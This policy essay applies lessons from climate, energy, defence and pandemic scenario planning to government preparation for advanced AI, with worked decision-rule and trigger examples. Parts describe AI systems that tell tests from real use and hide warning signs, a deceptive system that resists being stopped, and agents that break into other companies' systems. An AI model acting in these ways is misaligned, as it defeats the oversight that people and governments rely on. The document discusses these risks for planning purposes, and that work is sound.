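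The planners worked mainly with a rise of about 0.9 metres by 2100. They also used a high-end case, well beyond what they expected, in which extreme water levels rose by up to 2.7 metres. They used this case to find out which options they might eventually need, not to design the defences. Better use of the existing defences would be enough for the smaller rises, but the largest would require something much bigger, such as a new barrier or a barrage across the river.

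The planners then arranged the options as pathways that begin with the same modest steps and separate later. Researchers who study deep uncertainty call this approach adaptive pathways. For each measure, planners identify the threshold at which it stops working, monitor how fast that threshold is approaching, and switch to the next measure before reaching it. For now, the high-end case only requires the city to keep land free for a barrier it may never build.

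The date of a decision depends on how long the next measure takes to build. If a defence fails at a sea-level rise of *T*, the sea has already risen by *s* and is rising by *r* a year, the time left is

(*T* − *s*) ÷ *r*

Suppose a barrier is adequate until the sea has risen 1 metre, the sea has already risen 0.4 metres, and a replacement takes 25 years. At 10 millimetres a year, 60 years remain, so the city can wait 35 years before it starts. At 20 millimetres a year, only 30 years remain, so it has to start within five. The planners don't need to know which rate will apply in 2080, as long as they notice when the rate changes.

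The agency monitors sea level, the condition of the defences and new building near the river, among other things, and regularly reviews the plan. The 2023 update brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also set 2040 as the date for deciding what should protect London at the end of the century.

This solves much of the problem that RCP8.5 created. Nobody had to believe 2.7 metres was likely, or agree on its probability, for it to influence the plan. If scientists later reduce the figure, the city will have kept some land free unnecessarily but won't have built the wrong barrier. The method works less well if building the next measure takes longer than the warning period. An ice sheet that began to break up quickly could leave less than 25 years of warning.

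### The central banks' scenarios

Central banks need extreme cases to find out whether banks and insurers could survive them. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, has published climate scenarios since 2020. The scenarios differ mainly in when and how firmly governments act. In an orderly transition, policy tightens early and gradually. In a disorderly one, it comes late or abruptly, so a coal company's shares may suddenly lose their value. In a "hot house world", governments do too little and physical damage grows.

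Critics think the losses projected in the hot house world scenario have been far too small. In *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), British actuaries and climate scientists at the University of Exeter argued that many financial scenarios leave out tipping points and other severe effects, such as mass migration and war. A bank that runs such a scenario might conclude that 3°C of warming would hardly affect its loans.

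Using only the median warming hides losses too. In the Medium scenario, median warming is 2.9°C, but warming reaches 3.9°C at the strong-response end. If economic damage rises with the square of the temperature, it is 81% greater at 3.9°C than at 2.9°C. If it rises with the cube, it is 143% greater. The right formula is also uncertain, so a supervisor who asks about only one temperature and one damage formula will miss both uncertainties.

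In 2024, the NGFS adopted a new damage estimate from a study in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, which made the losses much larger. Other economists then found that faulty data for Uzbekistan had strongly influenced the results, and the journal retracted the study in December 2025. The earlier, smaller losses may still be wrong, since critics of the earlier figures had mainly objected that some effects weren't included at all. But the retraction shows the danger of correcting a neglected extreme with a single estimate. A range drawn from several methods would have been harder to discredit, and supervisors could have said which part of it depended on which study.

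### Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate scientists can give their extremes a physical basis. They know roughly how much energy carbon dioxide traps, they have evidence from past climates, and they can run the same emissions through many models, so they can say that a strong response to Medium emissions means about 3.9°C of warming. AI planners have no equivalent. Nobody can take the capability score of a British scenario and calculate a 95th percentile for how badly the systems would behave. AI storylines depend on arguments about causes, so publishing those arguments matters even more than it does for storylines about ice sheets.

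The AI scenarios also diverge much sooner than the climate ones. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect their emissions scenarios to stay within a fairly narrow range until 2030, while the British AI scenarios already differ enormously by that year. A flood agency can monitor sea levels for a decade before it commits to a barrier, but a department that waited a decade to see which AI scenario was coming true would be too late to prepare for any of the five.

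AI also changes faster than climate planners can revise a set of scenarios. More than three years passed between the first planning meeting for the CMIP7 scenarios, in June 2023, and the release of the final emissions data. If the length of software task AI can complete doubles every seven months, that length would grow nearly 50-fold over the same period. So far, the two fields have also tended to err in opposite directions. Climate researchers had to lower the top of their range, whereas the slowest OECD scenario for AI was already out of date when it was published. A government would therefore be drawing the wrong lesson for AI if all it learned from RCP8.5 was to distrust high-end scenarios.

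Thresholds are also harder to monitor for AI than for sea level, because an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become better at telling tests from real use. A plan that waits for a measured warning sign, as London's does, could wait too long if the system it monitors can hide that sign.

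## Lessons from energy, defence and pandemic planning

Most climate scenarios run to 2100, so nobody can fully check them yet. Energy, defence and emergency planners use shorter horizons, and some of their scenarios can already be compared with what happened.

### Solar power outgrew the scenarios

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes several scenarios in its *World Energy Outlook*. In the 2018 edition's baseline scenario, annual solar installations fall until 2035, when the world adds 90 gigawatts (GW), according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added about 100 GW in 2018 and roughly 600 GW in 2024, more than six times the scenario's figure for 2035.

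The IEA's baseline assumed that governments would carry out the policies they had announced, and many went further. It wasn't meant as a forecast, but that doesn't explain the errors in the other scenarios. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the most progressive IEA scenarios vastly underestimated solar. The magazine has an interest in the subject because it serves the solar industry, but a journal study of every edition from 1993 to 2022 supports the criticism. According to pv magazine, the study also found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, so readers couldn't have used that record to judge its solar projections.

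The highest solar figure in those 30 years of reports was 15,500 GW by 2050, in a scenario where the world reaches net zero emissions. The world had about 1,200 GW at the end of 2022, so it would have to add an average of about 510 GW a year, ignoring the replacement of old panels. It was already adding more than that by 2024, so even this scenario needs no further growth in annual installations, although it could still prove too high if installations fall.

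Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the error kept recurring. Each year the IEA updated its starting point to match the latest data, then projected roughly constant annual installations from there. If installations are 100 GW this year and grow by 25% a year, a flat projection of annual installations will be almost 380 GW too low after seven years. Next year's edition will start from the correct figure of 125 GW, so it will look up to date, but it will again project no growth. An AI team could make the same mistake by updating its description of today's systems while keeping an old assumption about how fast they improve.

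Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* reports that Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, also consistently underestimated solar's growth, so dislike of solar power can't fully explain the underestimates. Researchers often use IEA scenarios to calibrate those that inform the IPCC, so the two sets can agree simply because they share a low assumption.

The IEA now expects solar to provide about 80% of the growth in renewable capacity over five years. Before it expected this much, governments had spent years planning power grids with scenarios that projected too little solar.

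### What British energy planners left out

In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues compared 12 British energy scenario exercises from 1978 to 2002 with what happened. Seven had published enough detail to compare total energy demand. Their combined range covered the actual trend, but the government's own ranges from 1995 and 2000 did not.

The 1995 exercise combined three rates of economic growth with two oil prices to make six scenarios. The Department of Trade and Industry expected them to "encompass the likely range of possible outturns". The department used the same structure in 2000. Every scenario assumed steady growth, so none included a recession like the one that cut energy demand after 2008. More scenarios built from the same two uncertainties wouldn't have helped.

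Even the combined range was partly right for the wrong reasons. The scenarios of the 1970s and 1980s assumed more economic growth than Britain achieved, and they expected too much coal and too little gas. Engineers already knew how to generate electricity from gas, but experts considered gas too valuable to burn in power stations. Britain built gas-fired stations rapidly in the 1990s. Trutnevyte and colleagues call this an "unexpected known", a possibility that people overlook because everyone agrees it won't matter.

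In 1982, researchers at the University of Birmingham modelled a Britain without nuclear power, and gas filled part of the gap. Britain never gave up nuclear power, but this unlikely assumption led the researchers to anticipate the growing role of gas, which no other scenario of the time did. This is a good argument for keeping some extreme scenarios even when nobody expects them to come true.

Outsiders also widened the range of scenarios. The environmental group Friends of the Earth published scenarios in which energy use fell sharply. People considered them radical, but they came closer to actual demand than the official projections of 1979. The government had revised those projections after hearing from its critics, and the revised projections covered a much narrower range than the separate exercises had. Consultation can therefore make a set of scenarios less diverse even when it improves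 each one.

The largest omission was political. In the 1980s and 1990s, the government privatised the electricity and gas industries and opened them to competition, which changed the fuels companies used. None of the scenarios from that period considered this. The modellers may have left it out because they thought it wouldn't matter or because their models had no variable for it.

The British AI scenarios also leave out new British policy, though deliberately, and the energy record shows the drawback of that choice. A health department that tests its plan in all five scenarios could still be unprepared for a decision by the Treasury or the Home Office. It could reduce this risk by treating other departments' policies as uncertainties.

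This evidence has limits. For the period after 1985, Trutnevyte and colleagues examined only the influential exercises, most of them from government, so thinking in that period may have been more varied than their sample suggests. It is also much easier to identify the decisive uncertainty in hindsight.

More recent scenarios seem to have had similar problems. Researchers reviewed two decades of British energy scenarios, and *UK energy experts call for wider range of plausible futures* (Tyndall Centre, 2026) reports that commissioning arrangements, advisory structures and research cultures set the boundaries before any modelling began. Within those boundaries, it says, modellers overestimated carbon capture (trapping carbon dioxide and storing it underground) and underestimated renewable energy. A talk published by the University of Oxford (2026) argues that the scenarios constrained the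 debate about the future rather than getting the future wrong. This is too lenient on the modellers, because if every scenario relies on carbon capture, nobody tests what happens when it fails.

The current AI sets share many contributors, so they face the same danger. Asking those people to review one another's work would probably make the sets more alike. A government that wants a wider range could commission one set from people who have not worked on any of the others, and ask them to finish a draft before reading the existing scenarios.

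### How Norway sorts attacks into classes

Defence planners can't rely on trends, because the events they prepare for almost never happen. Iver Johansen of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which advises Norway's armed forces, argues in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* that scenario methods based on driving forces tend to produce futures close to the most likely one. The Norwegian planners therefore include any threat that could happen, however improbable.

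They describe each threat by who acts, what they want, what they do and what resources they use. They then remove the inconsistent combinations by morphological analysis and sort the rest into classes. Johansen's first version dates from 2006, and Johansen (2022), in *Scenarioklasser for forsvarsplanlegging*, revised it:

| | 2006 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actors, goals, methods and means | 4, 4, 8 and 6 | 2, 3, 9 and 6 |
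| Combinations | 768 | 324 |
| Pairs to check | 176 | 135 |
| Combinations that remained | 12 | 32 |
| Classes | 6 | 9 |

The six original classes were strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and military peacetime operations. In a strategic attack, a state uses large forces to seize part of Norway and demand political concessions. In a limited attack, it seeks the same concessions with a smaller force.

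The planners use each class to identify what the armed forces must be able to do. In a strategic attack, for example, the forces have to defend territory, protect vital infrastructure and help allied reinforcements arrive. A detailed case then specifies where the enemy advances and how quickly, so that planners can work out how many troops and ships these tasks require. Analysts can write as many cases as they need, and ministers still have only a few classes to remember.

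This would work well for AI. One class could be "an AI system stops running an essential service". The tasks would be to notice the failure, disconnect the system and run the service by hand. The health department could then write a case about medicine orders, and the Treasury could write one about payments, each with its own figures for days and staff. The shared set would need only one scenario for the whole class.

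The Centre for Future Generations chose morphological analysis for its AI scenarios partly because Norway's security planners had used it successfully, but it handled the last step differently. The Norwegian planners sorted all 12 combinations that passed the test into classes, whereas the centre grouped its combinations and then decided which groups were "must-have" scenarios.

### The attack that Norway ruled out

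Both Norwegian versions exclude an occupation of the whole country. Johansen considers Russia the only state that might attempt one and judges that it lacks the forces, given how long it would need to prepare and how NATO would respond. The planners also excluded any attempt to replace Norway's system of government, because they assumed this would require occupying the whole country.

In the 2006 version, these two exclusions rule out the 264 of 768 combinations (34%) that include full occupation, a change of regime or both. Many of these would have failed another test anyway, but the most extreme outcomes disappeared because of one judgement about Russian and NATO strength.

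In Johansen's 2022 revision, that judgement rests on the assumption that Norway stays in NATO and that the alliance remains stronger than Russia in conventional forces. But the revision also says that NATO could decay into an alliance in name only. Planners who take that possibility seriously should put the full occupation scenario back, at least as a variant.

Five weeks after Johansen's revision came out, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and failed to take Kyiv. The failure supports the idea that occupying a whole country takes more force than Russia has, but the attempt still caused enormous harm. A test of whether an attacker could succeed leaves out failed attacks that cause great harm. AI planners could make the same mistake by dismissing an AI takeover because it would probably fail, even though the attempt alone might shut down a power grid.

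Johansen also checked the original classes against later events. Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 fitted the "strategic attack" class. The attacks of 22 July 2011, in which a Norwegian extremist bombed government offices in Oslo and shot people at a youth camp, fitted "terrorist attack". Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 fitted none of the classes well, because it was unclear at first who the soldiers were and what they wanted, and there was no open fighting.

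The first two matches are fairly weak evidence, because the classes are broad and the person who designed them also judged the fit. The failure over Crimea is stronger evidence, because the classes were supposed to cover every external threat to Norway. They covered only combinations of the values on the planners' list, which had no suitable value for covert forces or influence campaigns.

Norway took years to settle on a replacement. A 2018 revision added a class called "subversion", but Johansen later rejected it because it described what an attacker hoped to achieve rather than what the attacker did. Almost any action could count as subversion, so the armed forces couldn't use the class to decide what to prepare for. The 2022 version has more specific classes, including unconventional warfare and influence operations. "AI catastrophe" would be a poor class for the same reason as "subversion".

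### How Britain builds a reasonable worst case

Classes work only if the cases inside them are varied enough. Britain learned this from its preparations for a pandemic.

For its National Risk Register, the British government describes each risk by a reasonable worst case, the most severe version that planners consider plausible enough to plan for. It arrives at one in roughly five steps:

1. The department responsible for the risk collects evidence about past events and ways the risk could occur.
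2. It sets aside the versions it considers too unlikely and chooses the most severe one that remains.
3. It estimates the harm to people, the economy and essential services, among other things, and gives the impact a score from 1 to 5.
4. It estimates how likely an event of that severity is within a fixed period, and scores this from 1 to 5 as well.
5. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, places the risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

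The lowest likelihood score means a chance of less than 0.2%, and the highest means more than 25%. The top impact score has no upper limit, so an accident that kills a few thousand people and a pandemic that kills hundreds of thousands can appear in the same row.

The worst case for pandemic influenza shows how the numbers work. Planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die. With a population of about 60 million, the calculation is

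60,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 750,000 deaths

A single case like this gives hospitals, councils and mortuaries the same figure to plan for and prevents each from choosing a comfortable one. But it also assumes a particular kind of disease, a particular way of spreading and a particular set of treatments.

### The pandemic Britain had planned for

In the National Risk Register of 2017, new infectious diseases had a separate entry from influenza, with a much milder worst case. Covid-19 fell between the two:

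| | Deaths in Britain |
|---|---|
| New infectious disease, 2017 worst case | Up to 100 |
| Covid-19, actual | More than 200,000 |
| Pandemic influenza, 2017 range | 20,000 to 750,000 |

The register had covered a disaster of this size in terms of deaths alone. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Influenza was a sensible priority, but the inquiry found that a pandemic caused by another kind of virus had been foreseeable. Two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks abroad.

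The 2011 influenza plan concentrated on coping with a disease that nobody could stop, and gave little attention to preventing its spread. When Covid-19 arrived, Britain had no system for testing and tracing people on a large scale, and it hadn't worked out how a lockdown would operate or what it would do to schools and the economy. A 2016 exercise on a MERS outbreak had raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but it led to little action.

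Some of the planning for influenza was useful against the coronavirus. For example, officials adapted emergency legislation they had drafted for an influenza pandemic. So a plan for one severe case can help with another, but only where both require the same measures.

The inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst cases. It called for a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, more attention to prevention, and analysis of how several risks could combine. In its January 2025 response, the government supported considering a wider range and announced a national pandemic exercise for that autumn. But the National Risk Register published the same month still based its entries on a reasonable worst case.

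Planners can check whether one severe AI scenario is doing too much by asking which measures each disaster would require. Here is a simple example:

| Measure | Deceptive AI runs a vital service | Terrorists use downloaded AI to make a virus | Automated weapons start a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can run services by hand | Essential | Some help | Some help |
| Checks on a few leading AI companies | Essential | Little help | Some help |
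| Disease surveillance and vaccine production | No help | Essential | No help |
| Emergency line to rival governments | Little help | Little help | Essential |

The British Take-Off scenario resembles the first column most closely. A government that prepared only for that column would have two of the four measures. Planning for a more severe version of Take-Off wouldn't add the other two, just as planning for a deadlier influenza wouldn't have given Britain a contact-tracing system.

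### Where the risk registers put AI

The National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response. The 2025 edition has no separate entry for AI. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that does damage gradually, and covers such risks separately in the Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025. The 2023 register already described AI as a chronic risk, with examples such as more misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness.

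This makes sense for some of the harm, such as misinformation, which can weaken trust over many years without any single emergency. It also avoids double counting, because the register already has entries for cyberattacks and failures of essential services, and AI could cause either. Staff who have to restore electricity may not care at first whether a person or an AI system cut it off.

But an AI system could also cause a sudden emergency that existing plans don't fit. For example, restoring power is much harder if the AI system that caused the outage is still interfering with repairs. A planner who reads only the acute entries may never consider this, and one who reads about AI as a chronic risk may expect to have years to respond.

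The rules for estimating likelihood don't suit AI well either. The government assesses the likelihood of deliberate attacks over two years and of accidents over five. A deceptive AI system could belong in either group, since it acts against people's wishes but nobody ordered it to. A department's "reasonable" worst case also depends on which AI experts it asks.

The government could address much of this by adding one acute entry for an AI system that disrupts an essential service and resists attempts to stop it. The entry should give a likelihood range and cover at least two cases, such as a system that a hostile state has tampered with and one that developed its own goals in training.

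## Testing policies against the set and keeping it current

A severe scenario or a new entry in a risk register helps only if planners test a plan against it and change the plan if it fails the test. The Government Office for Science recommends working backwards from a preferred future, running a policy through each scenario, and adding shocks. These exercises show where a plan is weak, but planners also need a decision rule for choosing between plans when one is cheap in most futures and ruinous in another.

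### Working backwards from a preferred future

In backcasting, officials describe a future they want and work out what would have to happen to reach it. In the office's version, they describe either a single vision or the outcomes they want in every scenario, then map the necessary actions from 2030 back to today. They also note which actions Britain controls, which it can only influence, and which would help in several futures.

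Suppose the health department wants every hospital in 2030 to be able to lose its AI ordering system for two weeks without running out of essential medicines. Read from the top, this invented plan runs backwards:

| Deadline | What has to be in place | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | Every hospital can order by hand for two weeks | Hospitals |
| Mid-2029 | A national rehearsal has found the weakest hospitals | Health department |
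| End of 2028 | Each hospital has trained enough staff | Hospitals |
| Early 2028 | Suppliers provide stock records that people can read without the AI system | Suppliers, under pressure from the department |
| Mid-2027 | The training has a budget | Treasury |

The exercise turns a distant goal into a budget request due within months. But it produces only one route, and any step could fail. In Transformation Economy, for example, two American companies control the leading systems and might refuse to change their contracts for a British hospital. The department should therefore test the finished plan against the scenarios too.

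### Running a plan through each scenario

For each scenario, the office suggests asking what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what the department should start, stop or adapt today. Here is how a team might test a plan in which an AI system orders medicines and a pharmacist approves each order:

| Scenario | What happens to the plan | Change it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | It works but saves little, because hospitals restrict what AI may do | Leave the savings out of the budget |
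| Open Frontier | Attackers outpace defenders and shut the system down | Keep staff who can order by hand |
| Augmented Growth | It works, but staff who depend on AI struggle when it fails | Rehearse ordering by hand |
| Transformation Economy | Pharmacists overrule the AI less and less, and the supplier can raise its price | Keep staff who can order by hand |
| Take-Off | Pharmacists approve orders they don't understand, from a system that may be deceiving them | Keep staff who can order by hand, and have someone count the stock |

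The office says teams might give priority to actions that appear in more than one scenario. That favours ordering by hand, which helps in four of the five scenarios. The stock count would come last because it is needed only in Take-Off, although it may be the only measure that would expose a deceptive system. Counting scenarios gives each one equal weight, so if only one is severe, the actions needed only for severe outcomes will rank low. Teams should list those actions separately and ask what each would cost.

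### How the health department adapted the national set

The British health department has published a short account of how it adapted the scenarios. It assumed high AI capability from the start, because it thought the question for health and care was how Britain uses, governs and gains from advanced AI, rather than whether such AI will exist. It then redefined four of the other uncertainties:

| Uncertainty | Question in the national set | Question for health and care |
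|---|---|---|
| Access | Who develops the best systems, and who can use them? | Can the health system deploy AI at scale, and what would it come to depend on? |
| Security | Will AI stay under control, and how well can malicious users exploit it? | Can governance manage the risks without making Britain less competitive? |
| Adoption | How widely do people use AI, and how much freedom do they give it? | How deeply does AI enter the system, and does it tie hospitals to one platform? |
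| Global cooperation | Do countries cooperate, or does AI worsen conflict? | Does Britain build or buy its AI, and can it influence international standards? |

The account doesn't list job losses as an uncertainty, but the department examined the effects on the workforce separately.

The security question changed the most. A team that used only the new wording could discuss how quickly regulators approve software without asking whether the software might deceive them. But the department kept Take-Off, along with Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so the material still included that danger.

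The team examined all three scenarios under the same headings, including patient experience, equity and the effects on health and social care, which made them easier to compare. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and people from the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and threats each might bring. The team anonymised the transcripts, sorted the answers by theme and used them to refine the scenarios.

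This is a sensible way to turn a general scenario into one that a hospital can use. But all three scenarios score 4 or 5 for adoption, so none of them covers a health service in which AI disappoints or patients reject it. In Slow Burn, public opposition keeps AI out of some health care, and many start-ups collapse after a market correction in 2028. A hospital that had replaced its clerks with software from one of those start-ups would be left without either the clerks or the software. Leaving out Open Frontier also removed the scenario with the most successful attackers.

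The department may well be right about capability. But a stress test is meant to show what happens if the planners are wrong, and including one slow scenario would have increased the work by only a third.

Interviewees asked whether a scenario is credible may object to its strangest part, which could also be the most important. The account doesn't include the number of interviews or an example of a policy that changed as a result, so it is better evidence that a department can adapt the set than that adapting it improves policy.

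### Choosing between a cheap plan and a safe one

Suppose the department has three ways to prepare for a failure of AI ordering. The light policy gives hospitals printed instructions. The moderate policy trains a small team in each region. The heavy policy keeps a complete manual system running alongside the AI. Their costs, in millions of pounds, depend on the future (all figures are invented):

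| Policy | AI works well | AI makes frequent small mistakes | AI ordering stops for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Moderate | 3 | 3 | 40 |
| Heavy | 10 | 8 | 15 |

One way to choose a policy is by regret, the difference between what it costs in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have cost. If ordering stops, the heavy policy is best and costs £15 million. A department that had chosen the light policy would pay £100 million, so its regret would be £85 million.

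| Policy | AI works well | Small mistakes | Ordering stops | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Moderate | 3 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Heavy | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The minimax regret rule picks the heavy policy, because its largest regret is the smallest. If the scenario team deletes the severe future, the largest regrets become 0, 3 and 10, and the same rule picks the light policy, even though nothing about the hospitals has changed.

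The other common rule is to pick the policy with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that ordering stops, and suppose the two ordinary futures are equally likely. The expected costs are then:

- Light: 1 × (1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 1 + 99*p*
- Moderate: 3 × (1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 3 + 37*p*
- Heavy: 9 × (1 − *p*) + 15*p* = 9 + 6*p*

Light is cheapest when *p* is below about 3.2%, moderate between 3.2% and about 19.4%, and heavy above that. These thresholds depend fairly little on the assumption that the ordinary futures are equally likely. If only one of those futures could occur, the lower threshold would be 1.6% or 4.8% and the upper one 16.7% or 21.9%, depending on which it was.

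Expected cost requires at least a rough probability. It also treats a loss of £100 million as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of £10 million, which may be wrong if the larger loss would bankrupt a hospital or if patients die. Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but it gives a one-in-a-million future the same influence as one that is almost certain.

### When one extreme future decides

The main objection to minimax regret is that whoever writes the most extreme scenario can decide the result. Small editorial choices can also decide it. If the writers reduced every cost in the severe future by 70%, to 30, 12 and 4.5, the rule would pick the moderate policy instead of the heavy one.

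An odd scenario can also push the choice the other way. Suppose someone adds a future in which criminals exploit the manual system, at a cost of £200 million under the heavy policy, £5 million under moderate and nothing under light. The largest regret for heavy rises to £200 million, and the choice becomes moderate, even if nobody thinks this crime is at all likely.

Adding a bad policy can also change the answer. Suppose a supplier offers full automation, which would save £20 million if AI works well, cost £30 million if it makes mistakes and cost £200 million if it stops. No cautious department would choose it, but its saving in the first future raises the regret of the other policies there, to £30 million for heavy and £23 million for moderate. Moderate's largest regret is still £25 million, so it now beats heavy. Expected cost doesn't have this problem, because each policy's figure doesn't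 depend on the others.

A department can limit the damage by working out what probabilities would justify one rule's choice under the other. In the original example, heavy makes sense on expected cost only if the chance of a two-week failure is at least 19.4%. An official who thinks the chance is 5% can see that heavy would cost £9.3 million on average, against £4.85 million for moderate. She may still prefer heavy to avoid the worst losses, knowing that it costs £4.45 million more on average.

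Deleting the severe future also implicitly assigns it a probability of zero. The objection to minimax regret therefore justifies checking that extreme cases have a credible cause before they enter the set, and reporting how much the decision depends on them, but it doesn't justify leaving them out.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed, uses the test results to design better policies. It has four steps, which planners repeat as often as they need:

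1. List the possible policies, the uncertainties, and the measures of success, and work out how they affect one another.
2. Estimate how each policy performs in many futures, without first deciding which futures are likely.
3. Find the conditions in which a promising policy fails, for example by scenario discovery.
4. Change the policy to reduce those failures, and compare what the change costs with what it saves.

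In the hospital example, the moderate policy fails when ordering stops for two weeks. If hospitals also keep extra stock of the most essential medicines, the cost rises to £4 million in both ordinary futures but falls to £20 million in the severe one. The largest regret is then £5 million, lower than for any of the original policies.

The expected cost of the new policy is 4 + 16*p*, which is the lowest of the four when *p* is between about 4.8% and 50%. An official who puts the chance of failure at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 30% would previously have chosen different policies, but now they can both choose this one without first agreeing on the probability.

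The method can't guarantee that such a policy exists. It also depends on somebody thinking of the extra stock and on which futures are in the list. "Acceptable" needs a definition too, such as the most a department can afford in any future. The new policy and heavy both pass if that limit is £25 million, but only heavy passes if it is £15 million.

### Whether the exercises change anyone's judgement

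All this effort is worthwhile only if officials think or act differently afterwards. The experimental evidence is encouraging but thin.

In experiments Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, management students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. That is probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. The other early experiment on confidence found the opposite, so the effect may depend on how people use scenarios.

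Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf's (2013) experiment on framing bias also used students. It found that scenarios reduced the bias, which is stronger evidence than the participants' high ratings of their own decisions, because people who have worked through a demanding exercise may want to believe it helped.

Phadnis and three colleagues (2015) tested practitioners instead of students, asking experts in transport planning to judge long-range investments before and after working through scenarios. The experts became more favourable to an investment if it would be useful in the scenario and less favourable if it wouldn't, so their confidence didn't uniformly rise or fall. After several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options.

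If experts' judgement depends on the content of the scenarios they read, a set without a severe case will tend to make officials less willing to pay for protection. A set in which AI is always highly capable, like the health department's, could make them too willing to invest in AI.

These experiments recorded what people thought soon after the exercise. They didn't follow decisions for years to see whether the outcomes were better, and none of them concerned advanced AI. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which people who had scenarios chose more robust strategies, comes closest to testing the quality of decisions.

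The Government Office for Science reports that departments use its scenarios widely, but wide use doesn't show that the scenarios improved their plans. Governments could run a better test cheaply. They could randomly give 20 policy teams a set with a severe scenario and another 20 a set without one, then ask each team to write a plan. Assessors who didn't know which set a team had used would then test every plan against a shock that none of the teams had seen.

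### Indicators and triggers

A tested plan still rests on assumptions that may change. An indicator is a measurable sign, chosen in advance, that the world is moving towards a particular scenario. A trigger is the indicator value at which a department has agreed to act. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand makes bad news harder to explain away.

The office asks teams how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure. Its scenarios contain enough detail to suggest some answers:

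| Indicator | In the British scenarios |
|---|---|
| Gap between the best closed and downloadable models | Narrow in Open Frontier, about 18 months in Transformation Economy |
| How often staff overrule AI | Less and less in Transformation Economy, almost never in Take-Off |
| Share of AI research that AI does | A large share in the two middle scenarios, with full automation and rapid self-improvement in Take-Off |
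| AI agents that act outside their limits | Rogue systems in Open Frontier, apparently isolated incidents in Take-Off |

A hospital can measure the second indicator by recording how often pharmacists change an AI order. It could also insert a few deliberate errors to see whether anyone notices, since a low rate of changes might only mean the system is good.

The fourth is the most useful for severe cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A severe-case indicator should register events of this kind so that planners can change the plan before a catastrophe happens.

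An indicator is useful if it can move an estimate across the threshold where the best policy changes, even if it doesn't predict the future. Suppose the department puts the chance of a two-week ordering failure at 2%, so it chooses the light policy. Then an AI agent at another organisation disables a backup system. Experts judge that such an incident is four times as likely if a major failure is coming than if one isn't. The odds rise from 2:98 to 8:98, a probability of about 7.5%, and the best policy becomes regional teams with extra stock.

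Triggers also have to leave time to act, as in the adaptive pathways that London's flood planners use. AI capability tends to grow by doubling, so the calculation differs from the one for sea level. If a plan fails when AI can complete tasks of length *T*, preparing takes *L* months and the length doubles every *d* months, the department should act when the length reaches

*T* ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*)

Suppose human checks stop working once AI can complete tasks that take one person 160 hours, or a month of work, and training staff takes a year. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, training has to start when AI can complete tasks of about 49 hours. If it doubles every four months, training has to start at 20 hours. At that faster rate, a government that waited until AI could complete 49-hour tasks would have about seven months for a year of training.

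### The OECD's assumptions against METR's measurements

The length of tasks that AI systems can complete is the best-documented indicator of AI progress, and it can be used to check the OECD scenarios. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task, has AI systems attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that relates the human time to the chance of success. The "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

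Hobbs and colleagues used evidence available up to October 2025. Their projection for software tasks starts from a maximum task length of 137 minutes, doubling every seven months. Elsewhere they give 217 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, apparently misreading METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes).

In the Progress Continues scenario, AI can complete 24-day software tasks by mid-2030. The annex on trends doesn't define the length of a day, but it treats 43,830 minutes as roughly a month, which works only with 24-hour days. The growth rate also implies 24-hour days, since eight doublings from 137 minutes take 56 months and lead to about 585 hours, or just over 24 full days. With eight-hour days, AI would reach 24-day tasks in 2029.

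24 days means 576 hours of human work, which would take a person working 40 hours a week more than 14 weeks, although the scenario is described as involving tasks that take a human roughly a month. A labour ministry that read "24 days" as about five working weeks would underestimate the length of the tasks by a factor of three.

METR's newer measurements show faster growth. METR (2026) revised its tests in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The table shows when AI would reach 576 hours, which is about 5.6 doublings from the 12 hours that the British office gives for February 2026.

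| Doubling time | AI reaches 576 hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | Mid-2027 |
| 4 months | December 2027 |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | February 2028 |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | February 2029 |
| 7 months (OECD assumption) | May 2029 |

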